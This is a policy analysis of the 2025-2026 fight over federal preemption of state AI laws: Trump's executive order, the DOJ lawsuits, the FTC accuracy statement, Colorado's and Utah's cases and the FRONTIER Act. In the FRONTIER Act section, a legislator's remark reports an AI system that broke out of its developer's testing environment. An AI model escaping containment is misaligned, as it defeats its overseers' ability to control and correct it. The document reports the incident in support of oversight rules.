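Democrats had little reason to supply those votes without strong federal rules in return, and Republicans remained divided. Hawley had not changed his mind, and *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) pointed out that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, wanted states to be able to regulate AI. State officials were already organized from fighting the moratorium in June, and in late November 36 state attorneys general of both parties wrote to congressional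 leaders to oppose preemption again.

Scalise conceded in early December that the defense bill was not the best place for the measure and said Republicans would look for another. A lack of votes better explains why it was left out, since defense bills have often included unrelated provisions. Party leaders who want a defense bill to pass have good reason to leave out anything that could lose it support in both parties, and the measure's backers had no agreed federal standard with which to win over Democrats.

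Congress passed the defense bill that month without preempting state AI laws. The White House had turned to its executive order against those laws before the outcome was known.

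## What presidents, agencies and federal lawsuits have done to state AI laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which targeted state AI laws, on December 11, 2025, while Congress was finishing a defense bill that left those laws unchanged. By late November 2026, the order had led to a task force, a lawsuit over Colorado's AI Act and a proposed policy statement, but no court ruling against any state AI law.

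### How easily presidents undo each other's work

Safety advocates were the first to have a president's support. In Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industries that matter to national defense, to make developers tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. The order also set civil rights protections for AI in federal agencies, according to Mondaq's *Navigating The Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*.

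Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Three days later he signed his own, which required agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, as DiResta explains in *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation on reporting in September 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office. A finished regulation would have stayed in force until the department formally repealed it. Without one, the reporting duty had no legal basis apart from the order Trump revoked.

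Agency decisions in individual cases can also be reversed. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review the investigations and orders it had begun under Biden, and to seek changes to any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC has since set aside its order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool.

The plan, published three weeks after the Senate voted down the moratorium, also addressed state laws. The White House wrote that federal AI money should not go to states with "burdensome" AI regulations, but that Washington should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws." It recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary grants, and it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to find out whether state AI rules interfered with the agency's duties under the Communications Act of 1934. Trump built on both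 recommendations in December and added lawsuits, but he left out the assurance about prudent laws.

### How the December order works

The Federal Register published Trump's order as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force. He gave the Commerce Department and the FTC 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to do their parts.

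Much of the order depends on a Commerce Department list of "onerous" state AI laws. The order would deny some broadband money only to states on that list, and the FCC's deadline starts running only when the department publishes it. The task force may sue without waiting for the list, but it had filed no lawsuits by early March, partly because Trump had planned for Commerce to identify laws first, according to Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026).

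| Instrument | Legal basis | Deadline | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | The attorney general's power to sue | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9; the department sued over Colorado's act and backed xAI's suit against Minnesota |
| Commerce Department list | Statute on the department's telecommunications functions | March 11, 2026 | Apparently unpublished |
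| Bar on some BEAD money | The BEAD statute | March 11, 2026 | Guidance still missing on September 30 |
| FCC disclosure standard | Communications Act of 1934, if it applies | 90 days after the list | Apparently waiting for the list |
| FTC policy statement | Section 5 of the FTC Act | March 11, 2026 | Proposed July 1; not final on November 29 |

Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal statute preempting state AI laws, and the proposal became the legislative framework of March 2026. He told them not to propose preempting state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or states' own use of AI. Those exceptions apply only to the proposed statute, so they don't stop the Justice Department from suing over a child safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one.

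### The Justice Department's lawsuits

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the AI Litigation Task Force one day before her deadline. In an internal memo, which CBS News described in *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, she wrote that she or an appointee would lead it. Members would come from the Justice Department's leadership, Civil Division and Solicitor General's office. They would consult David Sacks, the White House AI czar, about which state laws to challenge.

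Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, objected that a president has no "free-standing authority" to challenge state AI laws without action by Congress, according to MS NOW's *Justice Department launches “task force” to attack state regulation of AI*. He was right that the president cannot cancel such laws, but the federal government has often sued states by arguing that their laws conflict with federal law or the Constitution. The main difficulty for the Justice Department's task force is therefore finding arguments that will win.

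The administration's preemption argument is weak because, as Bullock pointed out, there is so little federal AI regulation for a state law to conflict with. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* compares the effort with federal control of airline prices and car emissions. In both fields, Congress itself chose to displace state rules. For AI, the administration is seeking similar uniformity through lawsuits and coordination among its own officials.

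The other main ground in the order is interstate commerce. The Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between states. Under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause, courts have long held that this power also bars states from favoring their own businesses or placing clearly excessive burdens on that trade, even where Congress has passed no law. Supporters of the order can argue that a developer releases one model nationwide, so a rule in California changes the product in Ohio. Pork producers made a similar argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) against California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very tight pens. Nearly all the pork sold in California came from other states, but the Supreme Court upheld the ban. AI laws that treat local and outside companies alike would probably be hard to strike down on this ground, although an especially heavy burden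 on interstate trade could still count against them.

A First Amendment claim may be more promising against laws that make companies publish information, because courts sometimes treat compelled disclosure as compelled speech. Trump told the Commerce Department to look for such laws, which could include California's and New York's laws on safety frameworks. However, courts usually allow more regulation of factual business disclosures than of opinions.

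In August 2026 the department also supported xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on tools that make fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). It did not become a party but filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the federal government's views on a case between others. The judge refused to suspend the ban largely because xAI had delayed in suing, so the ruling is little guide to how courts will treat the department's arguments. Neither this case nor the one in Colorado involved a frontier safety law.

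### The list of laws and the broadband money

For the Commerce Department's list, Trump relied on a statute that sets out the functions of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the department that advises the president on communications policy and runs the BEAD program. Publishing an opinion about state laws needs little legal authority because it binds nobody, so the objection is to using that opinion to take money away. Trump defined "onerous" only by reference to his general policy of "minimally burdensome" regulation, but he required the department to include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and disclosure laws that may violate the Constitution.

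States on the list would lose their share of the BEAD money not meant for building networks. An NTIA spokesperson still put that money at about $21 billion in September 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). New Hampshire, a small state, received $18.6 million for construction and has nearly $200 million left, as Keith (2026) reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*.

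Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union objected that the executive branch has limited power to change the conditions of a program Congress created, as Roll Call reported in *State politics color reception to Trump’s AI ‘framework’ order* (2026). The administration could respond by pointing to the BEAD statute, which lists permitted uses of the money but also lets the head of NTIA approve others that serve the program's goals. Trump told the department to explain how differing AI laws threaten broadband construction and the AI services that depend on fast networks. That explanation would link the AI condition to the program's purpose, as the courts require.

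State AI laws have little connection to broadband funding. Requiring a frontier developer to report incidents has no obvious effect on the cost of laying fiber in a rural county, and a power to approve uses of money does not clearly include a power to exclude whole states. Trump also limited the bar on funding to "the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", which may be very little.

Agencies may have more freedom with other grants. Trump told them to examine their discretionary programs, in which officials choose among applicants, and determine whether they could require states receiving grants not to pass conflicting AI laws. A state that already had such a law could instead sign a binding promise not to enforce it while receiving the money.

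The BEAD notice was due in March. In April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators to expect new guidance within a couple of months, and in June the head of NTIA, Arielle Roth, promised it during the summer. On September 3 the agency instead let states use some of the remaining money for another round of construction. It postponed decisions about other uses, and so about which states to exclude. Neenan (2026) reported the next day that NTIA said more guidance on those uses was not coming soon.

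On September 30, six senators from both parties and an independent pressed the department to act. Susan Collins, the Maine Republican who had helped remove the moratorium from the budget bill, co-led their letter. The senators wanted money for job training, telehealth and help for rural businesses. By then the delay was holding up that money for every state, so a legislature that had dropped its AI bills to protect its share had no advantage over one that had passed them, though it might gain one once the department published its list.

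### The FCC and a federal disclosure standard

In the order, Trump told the FCC's chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. This could matter more to safety advocates than anything else in the order, because the frontier AI laws of California and New York consist mostly of reporting and disclosure duties. A weak federal standard, if courts upheld it, could displace much of what advocates won in those states.

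Courts would have good reason to reject an FCC rule that overrode state AI laws. Congress gave the FCC authority over communications by wire and radio, which do not include training an AI model. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so the FCC would have to persuade them that the Communications Act covers AI developers. Venzke questioned whether the FCC or the FTC had the authority Trump assumed they had.

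The FCC could cite its power to override state rules that prevent companies from offering telecommunications services. That power might work against a state rule on the AI that phone companies use to run their networks, but it's a poor fit for a law on whether a chatbot could help someone build a weapon. The FCC had raised state AI laws in a proceeding on wired networks even before Trump's order. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, opposed FCC preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

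Trump's deadline for the FCC depends on the Commerce Department's list, and there is no sign that the department had published it by late November. On November 29, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reviewed the year's main attempts to override state AI laws without mentioning a list or a new FCC proceeding.

### The FTC's claim that state law can require deception

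The FTC missed its March deadline by almost four months. On July 1 its commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement about the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The power it rests on is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

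1. AI companies have told users, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give accurate answers and do what users ask.
2. Users reasonably expect this.
3. A company that secretly steers its system toward an ideological goal therefore deceives them, even if it does so to comply with a state law.
4. A state law that requires such deception conflicts with Section 5, so federal law preempts it to that extent.

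The FTC gives the example of a company that trains a model to distort answers to factual questions in order to correct "historical injustices". Honest mistakes do not count. The commission also does not object to blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks, according to Spencer Fane's *FTC proposes new policy on AI accuracy* (2026). The FTC (2026) named Colorado's AI Act in its announcement as a law that "appears to coerce companies" into altering their models' output for ideological reasons.

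The last step in the argument is weak, partly because the FTC concedes that a company can avoid deceiving users by telling them, clearly and repeatedly, that its system puts certain goals ahead of their requests (Reed Smith, *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, 2026). A lender's AI supplier could adjust its model to prevent discrimination, disclose the adjustment, and obey both state and federal law. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that federal law can also preempt a state law that obstructs its purpose. Colorado's law might do so by pushing developers toward changes that are hard to explain fully to users. That would be a lot to infer from a general ban on deception. TechFreedom (2026), a technology think tank, had already warned the commission in March that Section 5 "preempts no state law" by its terms, and that state consumer laws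 are valid unless they cannot coexist with it.

The privacy group EPIC opposed the proposal in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026). It argued that only Congress could preempt state AI laws and that the commission was trying to get around Congress's refusal to do so. It also argued that consumers expect companies to obey state law and to treat them fairly when they apply for a job or a loan. A system that complies with an antidiscrimination law would then be doing what its users assume it does.

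EPIC went further and argued that a discriminatory system may itself violate Section 5. Under Section 5, a practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Someone who loses an apartment because of a biased screening tool usually had no say in which tool the landlord used. EPIC cited as precedent the FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system, according to the commission, had especially harmed Black, Asian, Latino and women customers.

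EPIC overstated the FTC's proposal in places. It accused the commission of treating compliance with state law as deceptive, but the proposal targets undisclosed distortion and rejects compliance as an excuse for it. EPIC was still right to worry, because a company unsure whether its disclosures are good enough might decide that ignoring a state law is safer than following it.

The digital rights group EFF (2026) raised the First Amendment instead, arguing that the policy would let the FTC decide which AI outputs are accurate enough. Arnold & Porter thinks the likely answer is that the FTC would only be punishing misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. Enforcement would be difficult in any case. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* points out that AI systems already answer the same question in different ways, and that the FTC has no test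 for telling deliberate steering from an honest mistake.

The comment period closed on July 31, and the statement was still a proposal on November 29. Even a final version would not bind a court. It would also have little effect on the frontier safety laws, because a company can publish a safety framework or report an incident without changing what its model tells users.

### State legislation after the order

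States kept passing AI laws despite Trump's threats. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted 109 new state AI laws by July 1, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states that had passed at least one fell more sharply, from 39 to 29.

Brennen thinks federal pressure may have kept some states from acting, and the timing is consistent with that. But Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years, which could explain up to four of the ten missing states. Ten of the 21 states without a new AI law also still had legislatures in session.

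Average BEAD funding provides only very weak evidence that the broadband threat deterred states with more money at stake from passing AI laws. The 29 states with new AI laws did have less BEAD money on average, $742 million against $921 million for the rest. But California had not yet passed an AI law that year, and Brennen calculated that once it did, the averages would reverse, to $874 million for states with new laws and $780 million for those without. Party control also made little difference. About 61 percent of states under full Republican control had passed an AI law, compared with 69 percent under full Democratic control.

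The subjects of the laws changed more clearly. Legislatures moved toward child safety, consumer protection and data centers. Trump had told his advisers to leave child safety and data center infrastructure to the states, so some legislators may have chosen these subjects to avoid a fight with Washington. But chatbots for children and new data centers had also become bigger concerns in their own districts. The Associated Press reported in June that legislators had stepped back from broad laws on AI bias after governors vetoed or otherwise derailed earlier attempts.

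### Colorado's retreat

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the only state law that Trump named in the order. It covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, housing, health care or another important service. Developers and the companies using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in how the systems treat or affect people because of race, sex, age, disability and similar characteristics. Companies using the systems also had to assess the systems' effects and tell people when AI played a substantial part in a decision.

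Trump wrote that the act might force models to "produce false results" to avoid unequal effects. For example, if a model accurately predicts that applicants from one group will default on loans more often, a developer worried about liability could lower that group's predicted risk, making the prediction less accurate. But the developer could instead stop using data that stands in for race, or the lender could adjust its approval cutoff without changing the prediction. The act required reasonable care, not equal results, so a company might respond as Trump described but did not have to.

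xAI and the Justice Department went to court over Colorado's AI act. No court had ruled by May 14, 2026, when Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a replacement, S.B. 26-189. Broadband Breakfast describes the new law as "notice-based", meaning it relies mainly on telling people about the use of AI. EPIC complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

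Colorado had been trying to change the act almost since its passage, well before the administration threatened the state in December and sued in the spring. The law's disappearance before summer may therefore be less of a success for the administration than it looks. Polis had doubts when he signed the act in 2024 and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. A bill to amend it failed in May 2025. That August, more than three months before Trump's order, the legislature postponed the act from February to June 30, 2026.

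Colorado's regular session ends in May, so legislators who wanted to amend the act before its new effective date had to do so that spring or call another special session. Roll Call reported that a working group on the act existed by February and that supporters of AI regulation in Colorado intended to go ahead despite the order. Weiser, the state's attorney general, had threatened to sue the administration over the order.

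These facts suggest that Colorado would probably have narrowed the act in 2026 even without pressure from Washington, though the lawsuits could still have affected how far it went. A legislator who wanted to keep the testing requirements now had to defend them against business groups, a skeptical governor and the prospect of a long federal case. The lawsuits may also have made a quick compromise more attractive. Only an account from the negotiators, or drafts from before and after the suits, could show how much the lawsuits changed the bill.

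The replacement did not satisfy the administration. Seven weeks after Polis signed it, the FTC used the revised act as its main example of a state law that federal law might preempt. The commission objected that AI companies might still be liable when their customers used a product in a discriminatory way.

The replacement also left everyone outside Colorado without a ruling on the Justice Department's arguments. Courts usually dismiss a challenge to a law once the legislature has replaced it, because there is nothing left to decide. A ruling would have given other states their first real guide to whether the arguments were any good. Without it, the department could go on making the same threats elsewhere.

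### Utah's withdrawn bill

In Utah the White House used persuasion instead of the courts. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had introduced HB 286, which would have required developers of large frontier models to publish plans for public safety and child protection, assess their models' risks and report certain safety incidents to the state. It would also have given legal protection to employees who disclosed problems. The bill resembled the frontier laws that California and New York had passed under Democratic governors, but added a section on children.

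A Utah House committee approved HB 286 in late January 2026. On February 12 the White House's Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, which handles relations with the states, sent the Utah Senate's majority leader a one-page memo. It said "We are categorically opposed to Utah HB 286" and called the bill "unfixable". Roll Call reported that the memo gave no legal reasons. Fiefia, the bill's sponsor, later withdrew it.

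The memo was likely to hurt the bill. Utah's annual session lasts 45 days and ends in early March, so a bill still in its first chamber in mid-February has little time left. A majority leader has considerable influence over which bills his chamber takes up. Republicans control both chambers, and many of them would not want to defy a Republican president over a bill they knew little about. Calling the bill "unfixable" also ruled out the usual way of rescuing a bill, which is to amend it until the objections stop.

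The public record does not show that the memo caused the withdrawal. Keith reported in December that Fiefia had withdrawn the bill and planned to bring it back in the coming session, but Keith gave no reason for the withdrawal. Fiefia may have lacked the votes before the memo arrived, or run out of time. The White House did try to kill the bill while the legislature was considering it, and the bill did not pass. The intervention probably made the bill harder to pass, but it did not change Fiefia's mind. He already considered the December order an overreach and wanted any national framework to come through Congress.

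The White House's objections went beyond ideological bias in AI models, the complaint Trump had largely used to justify his order. It opposed HB 286, which had nothing to do with bias. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump that supports the order, wants a federal framework to separate child safety and transparency rules from "Colorado-style ideological mandates". By that standard, HB 286, a Republican legislator's bill on transparency and child safety, should have been among the easiest to accept.

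### The accord of September 2026

Trump eventually asked frontier developers for promises too. On September 29, 2026, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, use an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court, as NDTV Profit reported.

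Such an agreement cannot preempt state law, because it is neither a statute nor a regulation. The signatories still have to follow California's law on frontier developers wherever it applies to them, and Illinois can still require annual audits. A company that skips the outside audit it promised in the accord faces embarrassment, but skipping an audit that Illinois requires is illegal. EPIC told the FTC in July that companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had not kept the voluntary commitments they made at the White House under Biden.

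The accord could still affect state law indirectly. Companies can now tell legislators that they already undergo audits and that a state requirement would duplicate them. State officials could also use the companies' promises against them, because a business that advertises a safeguard it does not have may violate a state's ordinary law against deceptive practices.

The administration has since added federal staff without adding rules for developers. The Justice Department already had an AI task force whose sole responsibility was to challenge state AI laws. In November it formed a second to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI misuse, as Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*. The new task force is also the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House body.

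## The bargaining in 2026 over a federal AI statute

The moratorium that the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws and put no federal rules in their place. In 2026 the main proposals for preemption all offered some federal protection in exchange. The debate shifted to how much protection would justify preempting state laws, and whether preemption was needed at all.

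### The March framework and Senator Blackburn's bill

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the legislative framework that Trump had called for in his December order, as a list of requests to Congress rather than a bill. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". States would also have to stay out of areas "better suited to the Federal Government" and could not act contrary to the national strategy for "global AI dominance". They could keep their zoning rules for data centers, their rules for state agencies' use of AI, and generally applicable laws, including those that protect children and consumers.

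In return, the White House proposed better tools for parents, protection against scams and higher energy costs, and a way for people to stop others from copying their voice or likeness with AI. It opposed creating a general federal AI regulator and preferred existing regulators and industry standards.

These offers addressed the complaints on behalf of children and musicians that had helped defeat the moratorium, but they did little for safety advocates. Frontier laws like California's SB 53 again fell outside the exception for general laws, and the White House could easily argue that catastrophic risk is a federal subject. States would then lose their frontier safety laws, and no new federal regulator would take over the work.

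The privacy group EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", according to Broadband Breakfast. Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA welcomed it but warned that federal rules could face lawsuits if they were too restrictive for the risks involved.

Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican whose change of mind ended the 2025 moratorium, had her own plan, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would combine preemption of state laws with protections for children, intellectual property and conservative speech. Lennett describes this as an attempt to overcome earlier resistance to preemption, including from some Republicans. Supporters promoted the bill as a defense of the "4 Cs", conservative operative Mike Davis's phrase for children, creators, conservatives and communities. Blackburn had named three of those groups when she abandoned her deal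 with Ted Cruz.

Combining preemption with children's online safety rules might win over some members who would vote against a bare moratorium but had wanted such rules for years. But a broader package also gives people more to disagree about. For example, the White House wanted the courts to decide whether developers may train models on copyrighted work, while Blackburn made protection for creators one of her bill's main selling points.

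### The June draft

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks the debate changed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, in April. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Trump administration officials had spent months before the announcement dismissing national security risks from AI. In early June, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

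Days later, on June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. They were the first in this dispute to offer safety advocates a substantial trade. States could not regulate how companies develop AI models for three years. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a frontier model would take on binding federal duties, which Broadband Breakfast summarized:

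- They would publish a safety framework explaining how they identify and manage catastrophic risks.
- They would hire licensed independent auditors every six months, with full access to company records, staff and systems, to check that they were following it.
- Before releasing a model, they would disclose which risks they had assessed, what they had found and what they had done about it.
- They could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

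The draft would also establish in law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests models with companies' voluntary cooperation, and give it $300 million over three years. A future administration would then need Congress's approval to close the office. Another part would protect employees who report safety problems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

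On paper these duties were stronger than those in California or New York, which require no outside audit. But the freeze covered more subjects than the federal duties. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the freeze would cover a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on watermarking AI content. Neither law is mainly about catastrophes, so a state would give up consumer rules in exchange for audits that address the risks of weapons and cyberattacks.

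The draft let states regulate what happens at or after a model's deployment, but that boundary is hard to draw. If a chatbot encourages self-harm because of how its developer trained it, a state law requiring a fix could count as a rule about either the product or its development. The 203 state lawmakers who signed the June letter against the freeze warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast.

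The freeze would expire after three years, along with the audit and transparency duties, unless Congress renewed them. That limited what states were giving up, but safety advocates could lose the federal rules just as companies had learned to comply with them. Utah's Doug Fiefia thought even a temporary freeze was too long. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at the December panel that Keith covered.

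Two business groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the AFL-CIO, the largest US labor federation, and the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge criticized its preemption clause. Some members of both parties also criticized the clause. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had led a House AI task force with Obernolte, and the other co-chairs of a House commission on AI said that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

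Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but concluded that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. His criticism was more useful to the sponsors than Roy's because they could address it by narrowing the preemption clause.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require of developers

The draft covered so many subjects that up to eight House committees would have had to consider it. Obernolte and Trahan split it up, and on July 23 they introduced the part on catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

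Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who helped introduce the FRONTIER Act, pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment. She said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a company's duties would grow with its size:

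- Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it released it. It would also report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, to the Commerce Department.
- A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish a safety framework, follow it, hire an independent auditor every year and register with the department.
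- A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years would also hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization" to assess its safety measures at least every six months.

The FRONTIER Act counts development spending, so it would cover some companies that fall below the revenue threshold in California and New York. For example, it would require a framework and an annual audit from a startup that had spent $1 billion on AI and earned $60 million over three years.

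The licensed assessors would check whether a company keeps its promises and, for the largest companies, also judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The test for safeguards is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is hard to judge because the benefits could be very large, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance that a model will help someone kill thousands of people. The company would have to respond to each fix the assessor recommended, and the department would decide by regulation when the company must carry one out.

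The commerce secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, and renewing a final order would require a new finding of risk. This procedure would be the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. Violations could bring penalties of $10 million a day and, if willful, up to ten years in prison. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets an official decide whether to intervene.

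States would give up writing their own rules in exchange for a limited role in enforcing the federal ones. Their attorneys general could sign up to receive companies' safety reports and could sue to enforce the federal duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. If the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait.

### Section 9(b) and the laws it would displace

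In exchange, Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. Unlike the June draft's freeze, the bar has no time limit.

Savings clauses protect four kinds of state law:

- general laws that do not target AI developers;
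- rules for people and companies that use or deploy AI, as long as they put no duties on developers over a model's development or release;
- laws to protect minors from harm by AI;
- rules for a state government's own purchase and use of AI.

The clause is much narrower than the June freeze, but it would still displace the central provisions of the frontier laws that safety advocates won. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. The state laws' whistleblower protections might survive, because whistleblowing is not one of the clause's three subjects. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section of its own.

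Most of the bill's duties apply only to frontier developers, but Section 9 covers anyone who builds or owns an AI model. A state could therefore lose the power to require a catastrophic-risk audit from a smaller company that would have no duties under the federal law. The clause on incident reporting also covers all "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", not only catastrophic ones. If a state required the developer of a medical chatbot to report injuries to patients, the developer could argue that federal law had displaced the rule.

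Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) raised a similar concern about laws for patients and consumers. Its president, Brad Carson, said that the sponsors had fixed some of the problems in the June draft, but he objected to the lack of an end date and to the order in which the bill's parts would take effect. States would lose their powers as soon as the bill became law, while the market for licensed assessors would take years to develop. The bill's deadlines support his point about timing, since companies would have a year to publish their frameworks, and the largest would not need an assessor until a year after the department had licensed one with room for clients.

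The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* raised another danger. Companies could challenge the disclosure duties as compelled speech, and a court might strike them down but leave the bar on state laws in force, so the country would have neither set of rules. Courts often keep the rest of a statute when they reject one part. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence that keeps the bar in force only if the federal duties survive.

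### One reporting deadline under three rules

If a developer discovered at 9 a.m. on a Monday that someone had stolen one of its models, the FRONTIER Act would give it 72 hours, until 9 a.m. on Thursday, to tell the Commerce Department. If a state also required a report to its attorney general within 48 hours, that report would be due by 9 a.m. on Wednesday.

With a federal ceiling of 72 hours, the state could require a report by Thursday or later, but not by Wednesday. With a federal floor, the state's 48-hour rule would stand, and the developer would have to report to the state by Wednesday and to the department by Thursday. It would probably send both the same report on Wednesday.

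As its sponsors describe it, Section 9(b) would bar states from regulating incident reporting by developers at all, whereas a ceiling would only limit how strict state rules could be. A state's attorney general could sign up to receive the federal report.

The results differ for the deadlines that California and New York have already adopted for most incidents:

| State deadline | 72-hour federal ceiling | 72-hour federal floor | Section 9(b) as its sponsors describe it |
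|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours (invented example) | Displaced | Stands | Displaced |
| 72 hours (New York) | Stands | Unclear, because it is no stricter than the federal rule | Displaced |
| 15 days (California) | Stands, but the federal report is due first | Gives way to the federal deadline | Displaced |

A developer or a state could dispute the last column's reading in court, because the clause bars "new" obligations and the bill does not define "new". New York could argue that a duty already in its law is not new, so the clause would preempt only later state laws. A company could answer that "new" means anything beyond the federal duties, and cite the sponsors' summary. But judges give most weight to a statute's text, and some give none to a sponsor's account of it.

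Section 9(b) could also leave a gap soon after the bill became law. The department would have 180 days to set up the system for companies to report incidents. If the theft happened in the second month, New York's deadline might already be unenforceable and the federal system might not yet exist.

### Trahan's floor and who would apply it

On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that changes Section 9(b) to floor preemption, so state laws more protective than the federal one would stand. She had not released the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast. Politico reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, as Lau and colleagues noted.

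In July, Trahan had promised developers "a single, clear national standard". A federal floor does not guarantee one, because any state can set stricter rules. It would protect developers only from state rules weaker than the federal ones, which trouble them least.

Somebody would also have to decide which state laws are "more protective". Deadlines alone are easy to compare, but a state law might require reports within 24 hours and cover only stolen models, while the federal law allows 72 hours and covers many kinds of incident. Whether the state law counts as more protective could then depend on whether one compares the two laws as a whole or provision by provision.

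The July bill does not assign an agency to rate state laws, so judges would decide which ones survive. A company could sue to block a state law, or wait for the state to penalize it and then argue that the law was too weak to survive. Courts could disagree for years. Congress could instead give the decision to the Commerce Department, which would be quicker and more consistent. But Trump had ordered the department to list "onerous" state AI laws, so states would have reason to doubt its neutrality.

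At the December panel, EPIC's executive director, Alan Butler, suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections and leave any direct conflicts to the ordinary rules of conflict preemption. This would avoid some of these comparisons, because a court would ask whether a company could obey both laws, not which was better. The developer in the example could meet both deadlines by reporting within 48 hours, so the state rule would probably stand. Companies could still argue that a state law obstructs Congress's purpose, but the outcome of that test is harder to predict.

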